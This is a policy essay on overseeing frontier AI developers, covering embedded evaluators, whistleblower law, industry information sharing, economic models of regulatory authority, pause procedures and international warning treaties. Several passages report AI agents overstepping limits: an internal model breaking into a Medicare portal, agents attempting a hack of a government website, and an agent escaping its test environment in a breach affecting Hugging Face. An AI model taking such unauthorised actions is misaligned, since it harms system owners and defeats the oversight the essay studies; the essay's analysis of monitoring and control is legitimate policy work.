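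Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a stronger arrangement on 15 October, under which a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people and that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch. A worried employee can therefore tell someone who doesn't work for the company. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that does narrower reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results.

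OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

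| | METR at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six days | Meant to be ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
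| What the company may remove | Any non-public information except the general terms | Customer data, legally privileged material, some details of model design | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit on publishing | A cap on direct extracts from the agents' reasoning | None announced | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

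Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions there. An internal model broke into the Medicare portal, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it found that another internal model was dangerous, it could tell the committee but not the public, and its published terms name no government office it could turn to.

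OpenAI's rules on how assessors talk to its employees create another obstacle. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Such requests help an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but they don't help an employee who wants to pass on a concern without her managers finding out.

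The right to describe these limits is still valuable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), if OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and approves of the assessors, but he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, which is hard to dispute given the published terms.

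### Tracing agents from outside

Transluce had already shown that an investigator can sometimes find an incident without being given access by the company. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. It said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public SEC information and no changes to SEC systems. Transluce added new details of agents' activity on government sites the same day, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. Transluce had found the details using data it came across on the open web, and it brought them to OpenAI's attention.

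Its most serious finding was that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack of the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department checked its systems and found no sign of any effect on its website or databases.

Transluce also found rogue activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state government websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. It said some of this activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". The Census Bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, so OpenAI's disclosure and Transluce's findings may partly overlap.

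Traces on the web can show what an agent did, but often not whose agent it was. The website's owner may have more records of the visit, and the developer can search its own logs for a matching run. An outside researcher usually can't see either set of records, so a cautious finding such as Transluce's is a reason for OpenAI and other developers to check their logs, but isn't enough to accuse any one of them. OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's report.

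Transluce says it will continue its public investigations alongside its work at OpenAI. It should keep the two separate, because an embedded assessor that learns something confidential may later struggle to show that its public investigation found the same thing independently.

### What protects an employee who speaks up

Employees can notice a problem long before an outsider does, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation, according to Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees*. They also wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks. OpenAI had reportedly made departing employees sign non-disclosure agreements or risk losing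 equity they had already earned.

California has since passed a law that protects some of these employees, and the EU has extended its general whistleblower law to breaches of the AI Act. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would add federal protection.

| | SB 53, California | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees and independent contractors |
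| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk; a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law, including conduct that defeats the law's purpose | A violation of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology |
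| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or certain colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem | The employer or a public authority; the public in some circumstances | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company with authority over the matter |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025, not yet law |

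All three would protect an employee who is honestly mistaken, because she needs reasonable grounds for her belief but doesn't have to prove it. In California, if she shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The most difficult cases involve conduct that is dangerous but lawful. Protection under the EU directive mostly depends on a breach of the law, although conduct that defeats a law's purpose also counts. SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger when the company has broken no rule, but the danger must meet the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An employee who expects a model to injure ten people, and knows of no violation of SB 53, has no protection under that law. The federal bill would cover her if the company failed to respond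 properly to the danger, because it sets no minimum number of casualties.

Another gap is that SB 53 protects disclosures only to American officials and to people inside the company. If an OpenAI engineer had read the record of the Medicare breach in August and telephoned Services Australia, she could have saved almost a month, but SB 53 would not have covered her call. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency, but she would have had to argue about whether a foreign agency counts and whether the agent's break-in was unlawful. Lawmakers could settle this by also protecting a short, factual warning to the owner of an affected system.

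The engineer in the opening example is in a weaker position, because an odd log doesn't give her reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk. She needs somebody inside the company to take the log seriously. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and tell officers and directors about the disclosures at least once a quarter. These requirements would make it harder for her manager to ignore the log. Anonymity may not protect her much, though, if only four people have seen it.

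Recent events at OpenAI show why employees may still hesitate to raise a warning. The company dismissed three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. They later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. NPR's report does not link the dismissals to any warning they had given, and a complaint about a broken pledge would not by itself meet SB 53's tests. In November, California's attorney general, to whom the law directs employees, sued OpenAI over what he said were 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The lawsuit gives employees more reason to think he will act on what they tell him, but it also makes their reports a greater worry for OpenAI.

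### What developers tell one another

A flaw in one company's model may also exist in its competitors' models. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement can warn one another about such flaws, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data. They can also share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to steal models. The agreement permits nine uses of this information, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete security improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples that outsiders could check.

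The exchange could have helped after the Hugging Face breach, because other developers use similar test environments and their agents might escape in the same way. It would not have warned Hugging Face, which, like xAI and the Chinese developers, is not one of the six companies in the exchange. None of the nine purposes is to warn a victim or a regulator, and the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. Even if the exchange works, its members may not recognize the importance of what they find. For example, five developers could discover that all their models keep returning to the same industrial controller but not learn that it has a flaw, because only the security agency's analysts know about the flaw.

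Competition law makes companies cautious about going further. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging sensitive commercial information can help competitors coordinate prices or output. Sharing a jailbreak and the filter that blocks it raises little concern, but sharing release dates or computing budgets raises much more. An agreement to delay new models until every company had fixed the same flaw would also raise much more concern, even if delay were the safest response.

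The Forum says it has built legal safeguards to comply with competition law. The US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate competition law, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 explicitly exempted it. But that exemption has the same narrow scope and uncertain future as the Act's other protections. The Forum could describe a proposed exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. That would give companies a firmer legal basis for sharing and make it harder for them to use competition law as an excuse not to share.

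### Conflicts, leaks and false alarms

The strongest reason to distrust embedded evaluators is that developers choose them. Payment is only part of the problem. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but its wish not to discourage future invitations still affected how it drafted its report. Publishing the terms of an evaluation and listing every refused request makes that pressure easier to see. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. They won't be able to avoid scrutiny by inviting nobody, but they will still choose the auditor. A levy on all developers could pay for audits, with someone other than the developers appointing the auditors.

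Evaluators also learn valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, supervised work and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Restrictions like these could make an evaluator less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move there without waiting.

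If more people raise warnings, there will be more mistaken ones. The best protection is for people to separate what they saw from what they infer, as Transluce did when it declined to attribute some of the activity. A public accusation should require stronger evidence than a private warning to a system's owner, because a mistaken accusation can do lasting damage, while a mistaken private warning usually only takes up the time staff spend checking it.

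The reason to accept these drawbacks is that any one route will miss many problems. Suppose, using invented figures, that an embedded evaluator has a 30% chance of catching a given problem and raising a warning, an employee 20% and an outside researcher 10%. If those chances are independent, there is about a 50% chance that all three miss it (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). Together they would catch about half of such problems, compared with 30% for the evaluator alone. The advantage shrinks if the routes depend on one another. For example, if the evaluator can speak only to employees whom the developer has approved, both may miss the same things.

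Several people may also report the same incident, and the receiving office needs to recognise this so that it doesn't count one breach as three. But a second report may contain evidence the first lacked, as Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. The office can give both reports the same incident number and keep both sets of evidence. It should also tell each sender what it has received, so that an evaluator doesn't stay silent, assuming the developer has already reported the problem.

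## Who should have the power to decide

A warning can reach every relevant office and still change nothing if the people with power to act don't understand it. The developer usually knows most about a model but also has the most to lose from restricting it, while a regulator has less at stake and knows less. Either the better-informed party can make the decision, or it can share what it knows with the party that does. Economists have studied this choice for more than forty years, mostly with companies in mind.

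### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can overrule her subordinate, but if she knows nothing about the options, she approves whatever he proposes because she might pick something worse. Suppose a regulator must approve every new model but has enough staff to assess only one in five. If the developer knows which option it prefers nine times out of ten, it effectively decides 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), even though the regulator has the legal right to decide all of them.

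A subordinate gains real authority when the boss is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when there are several bosses, and all three conditions are common in AI regulation. If the boss investigates more to take back control, the subordinate puts less effort into finding things out because he expects her to overrule him. Developers who test less because they must report the results are responding in a similar way. A subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the boss's may also do better by keeping her ignorant, so a regulator that takes over a decision may start to receive less information.

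The paper describes a compromise called contingent delegation, in which the subordinate can start without approval and the boss can stop him later. Stopping him has drawbacks, so she intervenes only when the expected harm is large. The United States treats most model releases roughly this way. A boss who knows very little can also refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that rules out the most harmful option. A regulator could do the same without understanding the model as well as its developer does.

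### What a developer's advice is worth

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker but wants a different decision reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

In the standard version of their model, θ is how freely people can safely use a new AI model, from 0 (nobody should use it) to 1 (it needs no restrictions). The developer knows θ, while the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. If the regulator permits a level of freedom a, its loss is (a − θ)². The developer would prefer a level of θ + b, where b is its bias towards looser limits.

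If the regulator delegates the decision, the developer chooses θ + b every time, and the regulator's loss is b².

If the regulator keeps the decision and asks for advice, it can't trust an exact answer from the developer. With a bias of 0.1, a developer whose model was safe up to θ = 0.4 would claim 0.5. The developer can credibly say only whether θ is above or below 0.3, and the regulator then chooses the middle of that range, which is 0.65 if θ is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. When θ is exactly 0.3, the developer wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it gains nothing by lying. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, find an average loss of 0.0308 in this case.

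With N ranges, the regulator's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3,

where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The first term is what the regulator would lose if the ranges were all the same width. The second is the extra loss because the developer's bias makes them unequal. Once b reaches 0.25, N is 1 and the advice is worthless. The regulator then chooses 0.5 blindly and loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083.

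| Developer's bias, b | Developer decides | Developer decides, up to a ceiling | Regulator decides on unverified advice | Regulator decides on a neutral mediator's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.070 |

Delegation works better than unverified advice at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, but worse at 0.3. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that delegation is better unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, the switch comes at a bias (b) of about 0.29, where b² equals 1/12. These results are a reason to worry about having a regulator decide based only on what companies tell it, since the regulator would do better to let a moderately biased developer decide.

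The regulator would do better still to leave most of the decision to the developer. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that the best binding rule lets the informed party choose anything up to a ceiling of 1 − b. The expected loss is then b² − 4b³/3, which is lower than with unverified advice even at a bias of 0.3. For AI, this might mean that developers decide on ordinary releases while the law forbids the least restricted ones, however safe a developer claims they are. The paper also considers a neutral mediator who hears the developer's information and gives the regulator a deliberately blurred recommendation. Blurring makes the developer more willing to tell the truth, but the table shows that the gain is small.

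The regulator can also pay a cost c to verify the facts. It then learns θ, chooses correctly and loses only c. Verification therefore beats simple delegation when c is less than b², which is 0.01 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.04 for a bias of 0.2. To beat delegation with a ceiling, c must be slightly lower. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that in models of verifiable disclosure, people can withhold information but can't lie. Under those conditions, a regulator has good reason to assume the worst about anything a developer leaves out.

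### Approving or refusing

Many decisions about AI, such as whether to start a training run, are closer to yes or no than to a choice on a scale. According to *Accept or Reject*, advising an uninformed decision-maker then produces the same outcome as delegating the decision to the adviser. The adviser recommends some bad projects along with enough good ones that accepting the recommendation is still worthwhile. A licensing office with no information of its own would likewise have to approve nearly everything the developer recommended.

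A veto is more valuable if it changes what the developer proposes. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* argues that a veto does better if it leads the informed party to drop poor projects it would otherwise have carried out, and if such projects are common enough. This argument seems more relevant to dangerous training runs, since a veto would mainly be meant to stop developers from proposing them. Nobody has good data on how often developers would propose such runs.

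### What the standard case leaves out

The standard case treats being too strict and being too lax as equally bad, which is wrong if some of the damage can't be undone. Suppose that an error on the lax side does k times as much harm as an equal error on the strict side, and that the developer still chooses θ + b. Delegation now leads to a loss of k × b². A regulator that knows nothing can limit its expected loss to k/(3(1 + √k)²) by permitting only 1/(1 + √k). If k is 100 and the developer's bias is 0.1, the loss from delegation is 1.0, while the uninformed regulator permits about 0.09 and expects to lose about 0.28. The regulator therefore does better by setting a cautious limit itself than by delegating to an expert developer with a small bias. Verification is also worth up to 0.28 to the regulator, compared with 0.01 before. The burden of the regulator's caution falls on everyone who could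 have used a safe model more freely.

The model also leaves out people who are neither the developer nor the regulator. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* argues that when decisions impose costs on others, control should go to whoever has the most at stake. With AI, that may be thousands of strangers who can't run a company or staff an office. A regulator can act for them, but it may have its own bias, such as neglecting people in another country or favouring a successful local industry.

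The developer also doesn't always know the truth. In the opening example, the engineer had the log and the security agency knew about the flaw in the controller. If the developer's best estimate of θ has an average squared error of v, the average loss from delegation is b² + v. A body that could obtain both the log and the intelligence might remove both terms, so collecting the evidence can be worthwhile even when the developer has no bias.

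With several regulators, the outcome also depends on how many must agree to stop a model. Suppose five regulators each have an independent 80% chance of recognising a real danger. If all five must agree, they will stop only about 33% of dangerous models (0.8⁵). If any one of them can stop a model, they will stop almost all the dangerous ones, but also about 23% of harmless ones if each regulator independently sees a danger in 5% of those.

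Finally, verification takes time, and a model may do harm while the regulator investigates. If the expected harm is w, verification is better than delegation only when c + w is less than b². Pausing the model during the investigation can prevent this harm, but its users lose the service. The power to demand information is therefore more useful to a body that can also order a pause.

### Who can compel and who can stop

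Few public bodies have both powers over a frontier developer.

| Party | Power to obtain information | Power to stop a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one | Uncertain reach over models used only inside a company |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can compel documents and testimony | Usually needs a settlement, a formal proceeding or a court | Must show a breach of consumer protection or competition law |
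| California's attorney general | Can issue investigative subpoenas | Can ask a court for an order | SB 53 provides for fines, not halts |
| British Columbia's privacy commissioner | Can order a company to produce records | Can order it to stop misusing personal information | Concerned with privacy, not AI safety in general |
| Signatories to the White House accord | Promise independent audits | Promise stronger internal oversight | Nobody can enforce the promises |
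| Developers | Already have most of the evidence | Can stop their own models at once | Can restart them just as easily |

The European Commission has the strongest combination of information and authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a danger, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer to report one. A developer that refuses a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act excludes much of the research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could have halted the unreleased model in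 the Hugging Face breach.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models only by agreement, but the federal government's June directive on foreign nationals led Anthropic to shut off two Claude models for 18 days. The government used a very strong power on national security grounds before it had created an ordinary process for deciding when to stop a model.

Other officials have to start by demanding evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face breach. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta then served an investigative subpoena requiring details about the security and risks of OpenAI's models. The announcement came a day after reports that the FTC was likely to escalate its own investigation of OpenAI and other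 developers. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, so he can now also seek evidence through the court.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had less success. *The Canadian Press' OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) gives the sequence:

- In February the office asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and the shooter's interactions with its products.
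- OpenAI did not comply, and the office opened an investigation in June.
- In September the office ordered the company to produce the information.
- By 30 October OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

The case was still pending at the end of October, more than eight months after the first request. The investigation concerns whether OpenAI used personal information appropriately, including whether ChatGPT's responses could influence behaviour, not why the company failed to call the police. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the news agency. It is entitled to challenge an order it thinks goes too far, but in the model, months of litigation are part of c. If verification takes a year, a regulator may have to rely on the developer's word or make no decision.

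The White House accord of September 2026 avoids such disputes because it doesn't compel companies to do anything. OpenAI and other companies promised stronger internal oversight and independent audits. According to Duball, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta circulated a draft before the companies met President Trump, so a company the accord is meant to restrain helped write it. Zuckerberg called the result "a start". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that developers would have to make the commitments more specific. Until they do, auditors will struggle to show that a company has broken a commitment.

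A developer's own pause can be quicker than any government action, but it depends on the developer's willingness. OpenAI took five days to stop its internal model after the Hugging Face breach, and no outsider could have made it act sooner. Competition also weakens a company's promise to pause. Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

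### A design for stopping quickly and restarting slowly

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out in detail how to divide these powers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of intellectual work. The paper assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control, and takes no position on whether it should.

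The emergency channel would copy CRITIC, the system the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. According to a declassified CIA history, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. In the AGI project, staff would write the warning and the NSA would send it simultaneously to the President and the relevant teams. Regular drills would test the system, as the State Department's exercises do now, with a target of under ten minutes.

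Staff could act without waiting for a reply. Any member of a technical team could have a training run stopped by calling a designated senior colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the pause might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The President could also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection.

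Restarting would be much harder, because the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. The same rule would apply before training begins, after its first stage, before internal deployment and whenever the model gains access to new systems or data.

One worried engineer could therefore stop the work, while a large majority of experts would have to agree to continue it. That imbalance makes sense if wrongly continuing does far more damage than wrongly pausing. The arrangement also lets the people who see the danger first make the urgent decision, and gives the board time and evidence before it makes the lasting one. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could sabotage the project by claiming a safety concern, so a pause of more than an hour would need senior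 approval. Alternatively, staff could request a pause and the compliance team could review the request quickly.

The dissent procedure is for slower disagreements. It follows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews the technical question. A surrogate could argue the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal. AI companies could use something similar now. Duball relays a report that the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed had allegedly shared confidential information with independent evaluators. The company says they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Outsiders can't judge that claim, but a procedure for bringing an outside evaluator into a dispute would make it clearer what staff may disclose.

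The plan's greatest weakness is that one government would build the technology, hold the evidence and judge the risks. The board would be civilian, and Congress would give it binding authority, but someone would still have to appoint it. A single project would remove the commercial race that tempts American companies to weaken their safeguards, but it would also remove competing developers who might show that the project's claims were wrong. Researchers can't yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that following the rule would probably lead to pauses. A President who had set up the project to win a race might not tolerate many pauses.

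### Developers or a civil regulator

The pause and dissent procedures don't require centralised authority. A private developer, a civil regulator or a security agency could take the lead, or they could share authority.

| Who leads | Expertise | Speed | Secrecy | Capture | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Best on their own models; weaker on other people's systems | Minutes, if they want to act | Protects trade secrets, and also embarrassing ones | The company judges itself | A few companies decide for everyone |
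| Civil regulator | Has to hire or borrow it | Days to months | Needs secure premises and cleared staff | Depends on industry for facts and recruits | Courts and legislatures can check it |
| Security agencies | Strong on weapons and hacking; weak on harm to ordinary users | Hours | Strong, often excessive | May want the capability for themselves | High, with little public scrutiny |
| Shared, with a default | Each party supplies what it knows | Immediate pause, slower review | As good as the weakest member | Harder, since more than one body must give way | Lower, but each can blame the others |

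The case for letting developers decide is strongest when a decision is technical, reversible and mostly affects the company itself. An engineer shouldn't need a permit to choose how to isolate a test. A regulator that had to approve every such choice would soon be approving them without real scrutiny, and companies might be less candid with it. But the case depends on the company's bias being small, and that bias grows as competitors catch up and when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents.

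A civil regulator has the advantage that the public can see and correct what it does. It can publish its reasons, companies can appeal its decisions, and a legislature can change its powers. It usually lacks expertise, which is often a reason to give it better access and more staff. It can require evidence that rules out the worst outcomes before it approves anything, so it doesn't need to know a model as well as the developer does. But it needs enough skill to tell good evidence from bad, or it will rely on unverified advice.

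Speed is harder to fix because a regulator that can only issue fines acts after the event, and fines do little about an agent that is already inside someone else's computer. Australia's planned regulator would therefore need the power to order a short halt before proving a breach, as well as the power to impose penalties.

### Should security agencies lead?

Security agencies are already responsible for some of the most serious dangers. They know which foreign groups are trying to steal model weights, and a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may be unable to stop the best-resourced states without government help. Agencies can compare a model's abilities with secret weapons research, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did with Anthropic. They also have staff on duty at night and secure channels for sending warnings. A civil regulator whose staff have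 no security clearances is a poor choice to make a decision that has to be right within an hour when the key fact is secret.

But an agency has interests of its own. One that breaks into foreign computers may want a model that is good at hacking, and may prefer that the public doesn't get the same tool for defence. Even if the agency knows θ exactly, a bias of 0.2 in either direction means the public loses 0.04, four times as much as if a developer with a bias of 0.1 had decided.

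Secrecy also makes an agency's mistakes harder to correct, because a company can't challenge a reason it hasn't heard. Anthropic had this problem with the June directive. A civil regulator can also be wrong, but it usually has to explain its decisions to someone. Classification also stops other developers, hospitals and water companies from learning from the case.

An intelligence agency's expertise also covers only part of the problem. Its officers have no special knowledge of psychological harm to chatbot users, sexualised images or privacy. If they led on all AI risks, they might neglect these harms or, worse, treat ordinary conversations as intelligence. Giving one body control over surveillance, offensive hacking and access to the most capable models would also concentrate a great deal of power, even if everyone there acted in good faith. The government's dispute with Anthropic in February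 suggests that officials may not always keep safety decisions separate from other quarrels.

Security agencies should therefore be able to start a halt but not to decide alone how long it lasts. They could order one for a few days when secret evidence points to imminent and serious harm. Cleared staff at a civil regulator would see that evidence at once, and the developer would get a version it could use to fix the problem. The halt could continue only if the regulator agreed. This would cause little delay in a real emergency and prevent an agency from restricting a company indefinitely on grounds that nobody else had examined.

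### Sharing authority, with a default

Economic theory is mixed on dividing control. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that giving an informed subordinate control over one of two activities can improve his reports when the activities are complementary, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* finds that divided control may help unless the decisions are complementary. Safeguards and release are complementary, because a better filter makes a wider release safer. Letting the developer design the filter may therefore make the developer more candid, but the regulator shouldn't rule on a release without seeing how well the filter works.

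Shared authority also needs a rule for what happens when nobody decides, since each body may wait for another. Take a model that has entered someone else's computer system without permission. The process could work as follows:

1. The developer pauses the model as soon as it knows, without waiting for proof of what the model intended.
2. The regulator has seven days to lift the pause, extend it or set conditions. It can demand the logs and consult security agencies.
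3. If the regulator misses the deadline, a model used only inside the company stays paused, and a public service resumes.
4. If the developer withholds records that the regulator has demanded, the seven days don't start until it hands them over or a court excuses it.

A pause on an internal experiment should continue by default until the regulator lifts it, because it mainly hurts the developer, which can press the regulator for an answer. Restrictions on a public service should end unless someone gives reasons to continue them, because a shutdown also hurts users who did nothing wrong, including people who rely on the service to defend their own systems. An exception could keep a public model offline when there is specific evidence that it could contribute to mass deaths, provided that a judge reviews the case within days.

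Under this procedure, the internal model in the Hugging Face breach would have been paused on 20 July, five days before OpenAI paused it. The last step would prevent a company from gaining by delaying in disputes like the one in British Columbia, though the company could still go to court.

A similar seven-day limit on the June directive would have forced a decision by 19 June. The joint review of the evidence took about two weeks, so a regulator might reasonably have extended the restriction. But Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and officials would have had to justify the extension to someone outside the agency that asked for it.

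A default can still go wrong. A regulator that fears criticism may leave every internal model paused, since the research lost to a pause is invisible. A competitor could make a false report to trigger a halt. Requiring technical evidence of an intrusion would screen out most false reports, and publishing how often the regulator misses its deadline would expose habitual delay. The seven-day limit is a guess, and practice runs would show whether a regulator could meet it. If it couldn't, hiring people who can read the logs would help more than extending the deadline.

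## Passing warnings between governments

A regulator can order a halt only where its law applies. A developer may build a model in one country and run it in a second, and the model's agents may break into a computer in a third. Officials in the third country may have no power over the developer and may not know it is involved. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. If the company had told only the US government, no treaty on AI incidents would have obliged the US to warn Australia. Epidemics and nuclear accidents raise the same problem, and governments have had treaties on both for decades.

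### Diseases

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. Governments rewrote them in 2005 after the respiratory disease SARS had spread in southern China for about three months before China reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO). Each country must now keep a contact office that the WHO can reach at any hour. A warning then moves in stages:

1. Local health workers report an unusual event to national officials, who have 48 hours to assess an urgent report.
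2. If it is smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, the country must always notify the WHO, even of a single case.
3. For other events, officials ask four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? Two yeses oblige the country to notify.
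4. The contact office notifies the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and keeps sending details, such as case numbers and laboratory results.
5. The WHO's director-general takes advice from a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency.

A country that lacks the evidence to answer the questions can consult the WHO in confidence. The WHO can also ask the government concerned to verify news reports or tips from elsewhere, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours.

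The WHO's power to ask governments about possible outbreaks mattered at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health commission about a cluster of pneumonia cases. The WHO asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January. In 2021, an independent panel set up at the request of the WHO's member states concluded that the formal procedures were too slow. It said the WHO could have declared an emergency when its committee first met on 22 January, instead of on 30 January. The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish what it knew without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

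A duty to notify does little good if the recipient is slow to act. In the West African Ebola epidemic, most of the delay came after Guinea reported the outbreak to the WHO in March 2014. The WHO did not declare an emergency until August, a delay that a later review found unjustified.

### Nuclear accidents

On the morning of 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

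The convention applies when a country has a nuclear accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed a border, or could, in a way that could matter for safety in another country. The country that had the accident must then notify the states at risk "forthwith", along with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which relays the warning to others. The first notice needs to give only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. Information about the cause, weather, radiation measurements and protective measures can follow. Contact points must be available around the clock, as in the health regulations.

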